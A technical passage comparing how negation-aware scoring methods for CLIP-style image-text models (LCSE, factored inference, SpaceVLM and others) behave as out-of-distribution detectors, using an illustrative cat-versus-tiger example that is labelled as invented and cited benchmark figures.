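As before, $\delta$ is $s_{\neg c} - s_c$. The table uses the invented "cat" scores from earlier sections and Alshehri and colleagues' average values of $\delta$, which are −0.017 for images that contain the named object and +0.008 for images that don't. A higher score in the last two columns means a better match with "not a cat".

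| Image | "cat" | Factored inference, 1 − p | LCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.123 |
| Cat half hidden by a sofa | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.173 |
| Tiger | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.178 |
| Teapot | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.268 |

Factored inference gives the half-hidden cat a higher "not a cat" score than the tiger, so it has the same problem as MaxLogit. LCSE scores the tiger higher, but only by 0.005, and all of that margin comes from the text encoder's weak response to "not". The real margin would probably be even smaller, since the averages used here come from easier images than a tiger.

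The other scoring methods also turn into familiar detectors:

- **SpaceVLM** needs a wanted part, and for purely negated prompts Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues used "This is a photo". The detector would then compare the match with "cat" against the match with this general text. That is MaxLogit with a different threshold for each image.
- **CLIPGlasses** subtracts up to the full match with "cat" from the match with "not a cat". If the Lens works perfectly and λ is close to 1, the result is close to $\delta$ alone.
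- **Know-Thy-Not** compares the unwanted thing with the average match of the wanted things, so its formula is undefined when the query contains none. If the detector used all the known classes as the reference, the penalty would depend on how far "cat" exceeds the average class, which is what MCM measures.
- **NAES** reverses the match with "cat". Its image crops might help it find a partly hidden cat, but that would be better recognition of cats and would help a positive prompt just as much.

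Steering doesn't calculate its score from the match with "cat", so it could in principle add something. But its direction comes from captions alone, so it has no information about how cats differ from tigers.

### Why a search gains more than a detector

In a search for a kitchen with no fridge, an image's match with "fridge" can separate kitchens with a fridge from those without more reliably than its match with "kitchen" can. CLIP already has this information but counts a match with "fridge" in the image's favor, so a fixed rule that counts it against the image can greatly improve the results.

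A detector already treats a low match with "cat" as a reason to reject an image, so its score has the right sign. But it lacks the information to distinguish a tiger from a cat that is hard to see. Alshehri and colleagues acknowledge this limit for LCSE, which can't recover when CLIP fails to recognise something.

In a test with prompts such as "no dog", factored inference raised the success rate from 11.2% to 88.7%. A detector would get almost no better at detecting absence, though, because the plain prompt "a dog" already separates the same images 88% of the time.

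On NegBench's chest X-rays, SpaceVLM raised BiomedCLIP's accuracy in choosing between a sentence and its negation from 45.5% to 67.4%. This gain matters to someone who wants to use the negated sentence directly. But a suitable threshold on the affirmative sentence's score might work as well, and AUROC and FPR95 don't require a threshold chosen in advance, so SpaceVLM may not improve them.

Of these experiments, the closest to rejection is a search of CIFAR-100 for "Not a photo of a mountain". Unmodified CLIP often returned mountains, while SpaceVLM returned more varied images from other classes. However, most of the 100 classes look nothing like a mountain, so finding five images that aren't mountains is much easier than rejecting a tiger that resembles a cat.

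A detector could benefit from these methods if its query also named something to look for, such as "a tiger but not a cat", because the match with "tiger" would provide the missing information. But someone would have to think of tigers in advance, and "tiger" would then serve as a negative label.
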